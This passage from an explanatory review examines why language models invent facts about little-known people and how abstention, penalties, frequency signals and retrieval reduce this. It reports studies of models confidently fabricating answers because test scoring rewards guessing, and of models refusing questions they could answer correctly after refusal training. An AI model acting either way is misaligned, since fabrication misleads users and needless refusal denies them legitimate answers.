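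This result is weaker support than it looks. Features specific to Jordan presumably include some that represent basketball, so adding them may transfer a fact about Jordan instead of a general signal of familiarity. Removing them lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan from 73% to 42%, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much. The post also identified 106 features shared by three famous people and absent for unknown names. Removing these had less effect than removing 535 random ones, so recognition in this model may be spread over thousands of features. The test can't settle whether Anthropic's account applies to Gemma, because it used a different kind of feature from the one Ferrando and colleagues used, and because it used a base model, which has no default refusal to suppress.

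### A familiar name with unfamiliar facts

Anthropic's researchers offer an explanation for why Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, Haiku responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper by him. The same "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active as for Batkin. For Karpathy, some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these "known" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

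| Question | Is the name familiar to the model? | Does it recall the answer? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | Answers correctly |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | No | Declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No | Apparently not | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Apparently not | Gives someone else's paper |

Recognising Karpathy's name weakened the model's default refusal but didn't give it the title of a paper he had written. Once the model had started to answer, it used its general knowledge of his field to produce a plausible title. The made-up dissertations for Adam Kalai, all in roughly the right field, may have arisen the same way.

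This makes partial familiarity riskier than complete unfamiliarity for a model that can decline. Suppose a model stops declining once it has seen a name 100 times, but needs to see a birthday 30 times to recall it. It will decline to give the birthday of someone mentioned 20 times, and it will probably get a famous person's birthday right. But if it has seen a person's name 500 times and their birthday only three times, it will answer and probably be wrong.

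The thresholds in this example are invented, but the pattern fits Huang and colleagues' finding that errors made with near certainty were most common for moderately popular subjects. The evidence from inside models is weaker. Anthropic's explanation rests on a few examples from one model, and Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities the model partly knew, where the problem should be greatest.

### Recognising athletes and describing them

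*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, July 2026) measured recognition and knowledge separately for the same names. It tested versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The study covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category. The models had to say in one sentence who or what each was.

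Brzezinka looked for the familiarity signal in two ways. The first was a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell famous names from invented ones using the model's activations. The second needed no training and measured how widely activity was spread across a layer's neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity and the effective number of active neurons are:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

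effective number = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The effective number of neurons is 4 when four neurons are equally active, and it falls towards 1 as a single neuron dominates. The hypothesis was that recalling a known person would concentrate activity in fewer neurons than making something up.

Both methods worked at every model size. Given a random pair of one famous and one invented athlete, the probe ranked them correctly at least 99% of the time, and the better of two measures of spread did so 95% to 98% of the time. Brzezinka picked the best layer for each result, so luck alone could produce scores of about 70% to 74%, far below the actual scores. The measures of spread separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones equally well (97% to 100%), so they weren't just detecting something odd about invented names.

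The models' answers about the same famous athletes were much worse:

| Parameters | Probe ranks famous above invented | All five answers correct, strict grading | All five correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 99% | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 100% | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 99% | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 100% | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet under strict grading it described none of the famous ones correctly in all five attempts. Small models mostly got the person's identity right but added achievements that never happened, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Strict grading is probably too harsh, since it also penalised answers cut off at 64 tokens, but reliability still rises steeply with model size under either grading method.

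Every document about Lewandowski helps a model recognise the name, but the document counts of Kandpal and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact about him depends mainly on the documents that also contain the answer.

The internal measures were also much worse at predicting whether an answer about a famous athlete would be correct. The most promising probe, on the largest model, ranked athletes correctly 93% of the time, but only nine athletes in that test had errors. Other combinations of model and grading did no better than chance. A familiarity signal could make a model decline to answer about an unknown athlete, but it couldn't reliably detect a false title in an answer about Lewandowski.

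The Bielik models almost never used the signal to decline. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals, both from the largest model, and one was hedged, although two thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged declining, but it can't fully explain the result, because Google's Gemma 4 12B was given the same prompts and declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. So a model of similar size can learn to decline selectively, and the difference probably comes from training.

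Gemma's results also show that a working refusal mechanism is not fully reliable. Under strict grading, Gemma described 7 of the 42 famous athletes correctly every time and declined every time for another 7. For the remaining 28, it answered at least once and failed the strict test at least once. Many of these athletes are famous mainly in Poland, so their names may be only half-familiar to Gemma, which Anthropic's account predicts will lead to errors.

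The study is small, with 42 names in each group, and it tested the models' answers only for athletes. Claude models did all the grading, with no check by another model family. The signal was also weaker in Gemma: averaged over the four types of entity, the measures of spread ranked famous names above invented ones 91% of the time in the 12-billion-parameter model and 83% in a smaller one. So the near-perfect recognition may partly reflect the choice of names that are very famous to a Polish model.

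### Recall and fabrication emerge together

The studies so far looked at finished models. To see when fabrication begins, Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models partway through training, using 16,000 invented people whose biographies they had left out of the training data. Each of these people had a new name, so a model could do no better than assign probabilities to birthplaces and employers according to how common each was. Zucchet and colleagues adapted their method from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people.

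Early in training, the models spread their predictions roughly across the possible answers. As they began to learn facts about the people in their training data, their predictions about people outside that data got worse, and they started to favour particular wrong answers.

The researchers detected the change from the models' loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model that gives each one a probability of 1% has a loss of −ln(0.01), or 4.6. If it gives 50% to one birthplace picked at random and divides the rest equally among the others, its average loss is about 5.2. A loss above 4.6 therefore shows that the model is giving some birthplaces higher probabilities without any information about the person.

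Recall and fabrication seem to appear together because both use the attention patterns that connect a name to facts about the person. The models were developing these patterns during the plateau, before they knew anything about individuals. The researchers tested this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. Once these patterns exist, they also process unfamiliar names and can bring up a fact about somebody else.

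The models were still less confident in these fabrications than in correct answers about people they had learned. This is further evidence against the literal claim that models are most confident where they know least, and it comes from an experiment that controlled exactly whom the models had read about. It also means that a confidence gap that could serve as a familiarity signal is present as soon as fabrication begins. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people could bring the internal representations of names closer together, making unfamiliar names harder to tell apart, but gradually adding people during training did not significantly change their measurements.

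When some people appeared more often than others in the training data, the models left the plateau sooner, because repetition helped them build the pathway for recall, but they then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" were about eight times as likely to appear as anyone else. By the end, the model got the facts about the celebrities right, but only about half of the facts about everyone else. These models had 44 million parameters and no chat training, so the experiment can explain how fabrication starts but not how a chatbot learns to suppress it.

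### When better-known facts displace rare ones

A model can also learn a rare fact and still give the wrong answer because a more common fact overrides it. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overshadowing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The right answer is Yi Tay, but the model named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper about scaling laws. They also asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, and it named Yoshua Bengio, who is famous in the field but isn't African. Each model answered as if part of the question were missing.

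To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers trained models on artificial statements in pairs of groups. The statements in a pair shared most of their words but differed in one part, which determined the correct ending. One group appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then measured how often a model gave the common ending to a rare statement, divided by how often it gave that ending where it was correct. This relative error rate, R, followed a logarithmic rule:

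R = α × log(P / P_c)

P is how many times more often the common group appears, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Under this rule, raising P from 2 to 10 adds as much error as raising it from 10 to 50. All the training statements were true, so the errors came from competition between facts, not from mistakes in the text.

The error rate also rose when the distinguishing part was a smaller share of the prompt. This could matter for questions about obscure people, because the name may be the only part that distinguishes the question from thousands of similar ones. If someone asks for the birthplace of an American basketball player with an unfamiliar name, everything except the name points towards a big American city. The wrong birthplaces that Ni and colleagues collected fit this explanation, although a model that had never learned the player's birthplace would probably guess a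 big city too.

Knowing whether the model has stored the correct answer helps separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover overshadowed answers by comparing the model's predictions with and without the neglected word. For the question about an African researcher, a model might give Bengio a probability of 30% and the correct person 10%, but 40% and 1% when the word "African" is removed. Including the word makes Bengio less likely by a quarter and the correct person ten times more likely, so the method picks the correct person. In one part of the researchers' own test, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 22% to 50%. The method adds no outside information, so the model must already have had some of what was missing, but the method can't recover a birthday that the model never learned.

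They found that common facts overshadowed rare ones more in larger models. This is hard to reconcile with Kandpal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues, who found that larger models recall rare facts better. The artificial statements consisted of randomly chosen tokens, which may exaggerate the competition. The studies of real facts are probably the better guide for real people, so a larger model should still make fewer errors overall.

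If overshadowing caused most errors about facts a model has learned, those errors should be much more common for obscure subjects. Jiang and colleagues found only a weak tendency in that direction, and they think some process unrelated to the particular fact also contributes. But overshadowing depends on how much more common the competing fact is, as well as on how obscure the person is. A model can credit a fairly well-known scientist's paper to an even more famous colleague, while few facts may compete with the birthplace of a little-known player who had an unusual career.

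## Can a model be made to decline when it knows too little?

Most tests of language models give them no reason to decline. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, which is more than declining earns. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a better expected score than declining.

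"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined how ten influential tests treat uncertainty and found that nine gave practically no credit for admitting it. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so "I don't know" can score below a fabrication. Developers use such tests to choose between versions of a model, so they are less likely to choose one that declines when unsure.

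On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered almost everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The company's newer GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L from answering, which is above zero only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty has to be:

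L = t / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a threshold of 75% requires 3, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 70% likely to be right should decline, because answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average and declining scores 0.

School exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. The right threshold depends on the use, they point out, because expanding an acronym wrongly does less harm than misstating an elevator's weight limit. When they told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it declined to answer only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%.

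In February 2026, they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in the same way, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. They ran each model alone and with a simple check. For the check, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model declines. (Where errors cost nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.) Each cell gives the average score alone, then with the check:

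| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Stated penalty of 0 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check raised every score when the rule was stated, but lowered every model's accuracy when no rule was stated. A developer who judged by accuracy in the second case would reject the check.

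The models did worse with larger penalties for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. With one exception, they declined more often as the threshold rose, but still far too rarely. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

The study used default settings and wasn't a controlled comparison of the four models, so the table is a poor guide to which is best. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose GPT-5-mini does better under the scoring they recommend, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

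### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Other researchers found that models responded even less to penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, wrote penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers into the prompt. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, across school mathematics, graduate-level science and the very hard expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made practically no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as effectively "penalty-blind" when the penalty is only in the prompt.

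The four models Kalai and colleagues tested did adjust somewhat, and it isn't clear why Wang and colleagues got different results. The two groups used different questions, and several of Wang and colleagues' models were small. Kalai and colleagues also described the rule as partial credit for declining, though their own small comparison suggested that stating a penalty works about as well.

Wang and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence and applied the threshold rule themselves, instead of letting the models decide when to decline. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score (scaled by the size of the penalty) from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. So the models' stated confidence held useful information that they weren't acting on. But all ten models still scored slightly or well below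 zero, which is worse than declining every question. The rule works only as well as the stated confidence is accurate, and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, reported an average confidence of 91% on an exam where it got very little right.

A general instruction to be cautious has a different weakness. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model chooses which questions to decline. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 for perfect selection and 0 for declining at random. They estimated it by running each test twice, requiring the model on the second run to answer the questions it had declined.

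One study tested five models with four system prompts, each more cautious than the last. As the prompts became more cautious, the models declined more often and a larger share of their answers was right, but they gave far fewer correct answers in total. For four of the five, the index of how well a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't barely changed, so the cautious prompts mainly made those models less willing to answer.

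Across all 16 models in the study, the index depended more on which company made the model than on the model's size or accuracy. The Claude models scored highest. For five open models answering questions drawn from Wikipedia, the index averaged 0.48, well above chance but far from perfect.

### Using frequency to decide

If a model is poor at judging what it knows, a developer can try using a measure outside the model to decide which questions it should answer. In frequency-aware abstention, software identifies the person in the question, estimates how well the training text covers that person, and has the model decline if the estimate falls below a threshold.

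To set the threshold, the developer needs questions with known answers about people ranging from obscure to famous. The developer groups them by estimated frequency, measures the model's accuracy in each group, and lets the model answer only in groups where accuracy exceeds t. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports Llama 3 8B's accuracy by Wikipedia page views, though its subjects aren't only people. The model was right about 5% of the time for the least viewed subjects and 52% of the time for the most viewed. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only about the most viewed subjects, and it would gain very little. With a penalty of 3, it shouldn't answer at all, because no group is accurate enough.

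A documentation threshold for deciding when one model should decline may be useless for another. In *Beyond Questions*, 37% of DeepSeek V3.2's statements about the least documented entities were accurate, compared with 48% for the best documented. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy stayed between 43% and 46% at every level of documentation, so declining to discuss obscure entities would hardly have improved it.

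In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a working version. Their system uses counts to decide when a model should look something up, and they suggest that the same counts could be used to decide when it should decline. The system first counts how often the names in a question appear in the four-trillion-token corpus used to train the OLMo 2 models, and triggers a lookup if the average is below 1,000. Then, as the model writes, the system checks pairs of names that a sentence connects, such as a film and its director. It also triggers a lookup if the two never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus.

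The check on pairs matters more than the count of single names. In one test with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, removing the check on pairs lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while removing the count of single names lowered it by 2.5. This fits the pattern Kandpal and colleagues found in their document counts.

The averaging in the first check would be a problem for questions that pair an obscure person with a famous one. Suppose someone asks whether Piotr Lis, the invented private individual from earlier, ever met Albert Einstein. If Lis has five mentions and Einstein five million, the average is about 2.5 million, and the question passes the check. Using the lowest count instead would be a safer way to decide when the model should refuse.

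### A thousand questions

A hypothetical example illustrates what frequency-aware abstention can gain. Suppose users ask a model 200 questions about well-documented people and 800 about sparsely documented people. The model answers 90% of the first group correctly and 15% of the second.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
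| Answer everything | 300 | 700 | 0 | −400 | −1,800 | −6,000 |
| Decline all sparsely documented people | 180 | 20 | 800 | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| The same, but the signal missorts 10% of each group | 174 | 86 | 740 | 88 | −84 | −600 |

With perfect sorting, wrong answers fall from 700 to 20. The model also gives 120 fewer correct answers, because it would have got 15% of the 800 declined questions right.

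The third row is closer to what a real signal could do. The signal there wrongly treats 20 of the questions about well-documented people as obscure, so the model answers the other 180 and gets 162 right and 18 wrong. The signal also lets through 80 questions about sparsely documented people, of which the model gets 12 right and 68 wrong. Compared with perfect sorting, the user loses only six correct answers but gets more than four times as many wrong ones, mainly because the obscure group is so large, at 800 questions. With a penalty of 3, this policy does worse than declining everything, even though the signal sorts 90% of the questions correctly.

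*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing methods at equal coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Otherwise a method can look more accurate just because it answers less. If abstaining leaves the answers themselves unchanged, the share of answers that are wrong is:

risk = (r₀ − (1 − c) × G) / c

Here r₀ is the share of answers that are wrong when the model answers every question, c is the coverage, and G is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong. In the third row, r₀ is 0.70, c is 0.26 and G is 614/740, or 0.83, so the risk is 0.33. Declining questions lowers the risk only to the extent that G exceeds r₀. If the model declined 740 questions at random, G would be 0.70 and the risk would stay at 0.70.

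### Comparing the signals

The number of times the training text mentions someone is the most direct measure of how well documented they are, but usually only the developer has that number. Everyone else needs a stand-in, such as page views.

A developer could also ask the model how popular a person is. Mozafari and colleagues had two OLMo models rate people from 0 to 1,000 and choose the more popular of two people. For the larger model, the rank correlation with true mention counts was 0.76 for the ratings and 0.84 for the choices, compared with 0.82 for page views. Among the 200 least mentioned people, the correlation was 0.20 for the ratings and 0.14 for the choices, compared with 0.003 for page views. A model's own estimate is about as good as page views for telling well-known people from obscure ones, and it also works for people without a Wikipedia page. However, it is too inaccurate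 to distinguish someone with twenty mentions from someone with two.

Signals from the model's answer can take account of the fact in question as well as the person. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten of them on PopQA. The table gives averages over 11 models for eight of the ten. The ranking column shows how often a randomly picked right answer scores above a randomly picked wrong one (chance is 50%):

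| Signal | Ranks right above wrong | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading activations at the end of the answer | 88% | 0.14 |
| Answer probability | 84% | 0.39 |
| Probe reading activations at the end of the question | 82% | 0.08 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 80% | 0.33 |
| Separate classifier trained to predict correctness | 78% | 0.09 |
| Stated confidence | 66% | 0.61 |
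| Score from attention heads | 61% | 0.05 |
| Score from hidden activations | 57% | 0.05 |

The ranking column matters more for deciding when to decline. If a signal ranks answers well but is always too high, a developer can raise the threshold, much as Ni and colleagues removed most calibration error by relabelling confidence. No threshold will help if the signal ranks answers badly, so the last two rows are close to useless for abstention even though they have the lowest calibration errors in the table.

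Stated confidence was much worse at sorting than answer probability, though it is the only signal in the table that any user can obtain. Its meaning can also be unclear. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no answer. Depending on the model, they did so in 7% to 80% of refusals. Some Claude models often reported 95% to 98% instead, plausibly to express confidence in the decision to decline.

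The best probe has only a small lead over answer probability, and probes need access to a model's activations and, in this study, 2,000 training questions from each question set. Nearly all the signals did worse on SciQ, a set of science questions, than on PopQA. On SciQ, the best probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 68% for answer probability. One reason may be that PopQA includes many subjects about which a model has no information, and the resulting errors are the easiest to spot. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

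A simulation by Xia and colleagues indicates how well frequency could work, though they didn't test frequency itself. They gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions its own difficulty and scored every answer by that difficulty alone. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated, and they ranked right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time. Frequency is the same kind of signal, since it is fixed before the model answers. It can be used to identify hard questions, but if a model gives two different birthdays for Piotr Lis, both answers get the same score.

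### Agreement between repeated answers

Xia and colleagues also left out agreement between repeated answers, because their own measures rely on repetition. The SimpleQA case study fills some of the gap. Accuracy minus the score at a penalty of 1 gives the share of wrong answers, so the published scores reveal roughly what the two-answer check removed when no rule was stated:

| Model | Wrong answers, alone and with the check | Correct answers, alone and with the check | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
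|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28%, 9% | 71%, 61% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 44%, 14% | 49%, 42% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 47%, 15% | 49%, 36% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30%, 20% | 37%, 34% | 77% |

For three of the four models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. That is a strong result for a method that needs no training, no access to the model's internals and no data about the person. However, it requires generating each answer twice and comparing the two.

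The check would probably have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. It can't catch a guess that comes out the same every time, such as the "politician" answers that Chauhan found. It also works only if the software picks words with some randomness. If the software always picks the most likely word, a model will give the same invented birthday every time, so the agreement won't be evidence that the birthday is right.

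### When the name is familiar but the fact isn't

How often a person appears in the training data is not enough to tell whether a model knows a particular fact about them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* measured how much this matters by dividing Llama 3 8B's wrong answers into two groups. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the question. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, the wrong answer had drawn on something the model associated with the subject. For example, the model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because it has read about Obama and Chicago together many times. If blocking the name changed the predictions little, the model was guessing from general patterns.

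The researchers then tested how well several signals separated each group from correct answers, on the same scale as above:

| Signal | Errors from general patterns | Errors from associations |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 93% | 69% |
| Page views | 87% | 48% |
| Answer probability | 86% | 49% |

Page views work well on the first group but no better than chance on the second, the errors that come from associations. Answer probability has the same weakness, so combining the two might not help much. Only 16% of the wrong answers in this data came from associations, but the share may be higher in practice because these errors cluster around popular subjects, which users ask about more. Frequency is therefore a reasonable guide for private individuals, but it fails for half-familiar names such as Andrej Karpathy's.

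A model can also decline questions it would have answered correctly. It may be able to infer a little-known person's nationality, or know their occupation because the few existing documents all mention it. In the thousand questions, even perfect sorting by frequency rejects 120 such correct answers. A perfect signal for individual facts would keep all 300 correct answers and let through none of the 700 errors. A developer could recover some of the lost answers by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of fact, such as a low one for nationality and a high one for birthdays.

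Shared names can cause the more dangerous error, which is answering when the model knows too little. A private individual called John Smith can pass the threshold because the count includes mentions of other John Smiths. Aliases have the opposite effect, since a count of one spelling misses documents that use another. Min, Zhang and colleagues accept these undercounts because an unnecessary search takes only a little time. That argument is weaker for abstention, where an unnecessary refusal leaves the user without an answer the model could have given.

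When a model's training text is not public, counts from an open corpus may be a fair substitute. Min, Zhang and colleagues used the OLMo 2 corpus to decide when Llama, Qwen and GPT models should look something up, and accuracy improved for all of them. The substitute gets worse as the corpus ages, since a corpus from 2024 has no record of anyone who became known in 2026.

Even an ideal count would miss questions that have no answer. For example, "When did Marie Curie win the Fields Medal?" has no answer because she never won it, even though her life is very well documented. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses one score for whether a question has an answer and another for whether the model's answer is right. In models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, a threshold on the first score alone couldn't keep wrong answers to an acceptable level, because right and wrong answers had similar scores.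 The method therefore has the model answer only if both scores are high enough.

### Correct answers withheld

Any imperfect signal makes a model refuse some questions it would have answered correctly, which researchers call over-refusal. By the figures above, the two-answer check withheld about 8% of Claude Opus 4.5's correct answers, 14% of Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5's, and 27% of Grok 4's.

GPT-5-mini's refusals look well chosen by comparison. When Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly all the questions it had declined before. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in ten of the refusals had withheld a correct answer. But before that change, it was right on just 43% of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of 1 per error it should have declined more.

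Training a model to refuse can also make it decline questions it could have answered correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that after such training, Llama 3 8B declined 82% of the questions on which it had guessed from general patterns, but also 29.5% of those it used to get right. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on requests from real users and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, refused notably more often than the others, and did so needlessly in 25% of cases.

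Whether declining improves a model's score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) asked models about rarely documented facts, such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. DeepSeek-V3 got 75% right and 22% wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got 69% right and 17% wrong, and declined 15%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, DeepSeek-V3 scores very slightly higher, but if a wrong answer loses three, Claude Sonnet 4 is clearly ahead. A preview of Gemini 3 Pro got 90% right and beats both at either penalty, but it never declined, so it answered wrongly whenever it didn't know. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 39 questions, so small differences mean little.

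In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues found a similar trade-off within one model family. Their 3,000 questions covered invented people and things, events after the models' training data ended, obscure true facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. GPT-4o mini declined or hedged in 28% of its replies, the lowest share of any model, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%, the highest. Software sorted the replies, and a comparison with human judgements showed that it exaggerated the differences between models.

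Claude 4.5 Haiku gave an unhedged right answer to 3% of the questions and an unhedged wrong one to 11%. Claude 5 Sonnet gave more of both, with 10% right and 16% wrong. By the penalty rule, Sonnet's extra answers are worth having only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone looking for a forgotten musician's birthplace might accept that trade-off, but an employer checking an applicant's past probably shouldn't.

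## Does looking people up solve the problem?

Many chatbots can search for documents and answer from what they find, which researchers call retrieval. Unlike declining to answer, retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned. It prevents many fabrications, but only when somebody has written the fact down where a search engine can find it. It therefore works least well for little-known people, the ones models are most likely to invent facts about. In the FActScore test of 2023, for example, PerplexityAI searched the web and still scored lower on lesser-known people.

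### From a name to an answer

Suppose a user asks where Piotr Lis, the invented private person from earlier sections, went to school. The system first turns the question into a search query. If the query leaves out a town or employer the user mentioned earlier, the search may return pages about other people. The query can also miss pages that use a nickname, a former surname or a different alphabet.

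A search engine then ranks the available pages. An older method, BM25, scores a page by how often it contains the words in the query, and gives more weight to rare words. Newer methods turn the query and each page into lists of numbers and compare those, so they can match a page that uses different wording. With either method, the right page may not exist, or it may rank below pages about better-known people. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured this second problem for scientific papers. Given the same kind of clue about the research, BM25 ranked the right paper first 85% of the time when its name was unique, but only 59% when other papers shared the name.

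Next, the system has to work out which pages are about the right Piotr Lis. Simple systems have no separate step for this. They paste the top results into the model's prompt, and the model has to tell the people apart while it writes the answer. It may also misread a page or add a detail that no page contains.

These errors add up. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process works about 66% of the time.

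### Looking up only the obscure

Early retrieval systems could make answers worse. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with each PopQA question. They compared its answers with those it gave from memory:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

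Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of seven percentage points. The gains were mostly on less popular subjects. On popular ones, GPT-3 often did as well or better without retrieval.

The quality of the retrieved paragraph explains most of this. It contained the right answer for only 42% of the questions, and GPT-3 got about 84% of those right, judging by the published figures. When the paragraph lacked the answer, GPT-3 was right about 10% of the time, compared with about 22% if it had answered the same questions from memory.

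Mallen and colleagues' solution was adaptive retrieval, which looks up a subject only if its popularity falls below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of fact, such as occupation or place of birth, choosing the value that gave the most correct answers on practice questions. The best version got 46.5% of the questions right, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated every question the same way. It used retrieved paragraphs for less popular subjects and background passages written by GPT-3 itself for popular ones. Smaller models gained little, because they had stored so few facts that almost every question required a lookup.

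These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current systems can run several searches and read many pages, and their models recall more facts. A popularity threshold for deciding when to search also has to suit the model. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4's statements from memory were least accurate for the best-documented entities, and a rule that looked up only obscure entities would skip these.

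### Search in newer models

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models with and without web search. Its questions are about legal cases, medical guidelines, scientific research and computer code, but many of them, like questions about little-known people, depend on details that few documents contain.

Each conversation had an opening question and two follow-ups, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Software then split the answers into separate claims, found the cited sources and read them in full. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For code, a whole answer counted if it used a package or function that doesn't exist. The table shows the hallucination rates, in percent:

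| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) alone | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Code | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It helped most with research and medicine. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's answers about law or Claude's about code, where the rates rose slightly. Both models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

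These rates probably overstate how often the models stated something false, because a true claim with the wrong citation also counts. The software agreed with human judges on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 93% agreement between the two humans.

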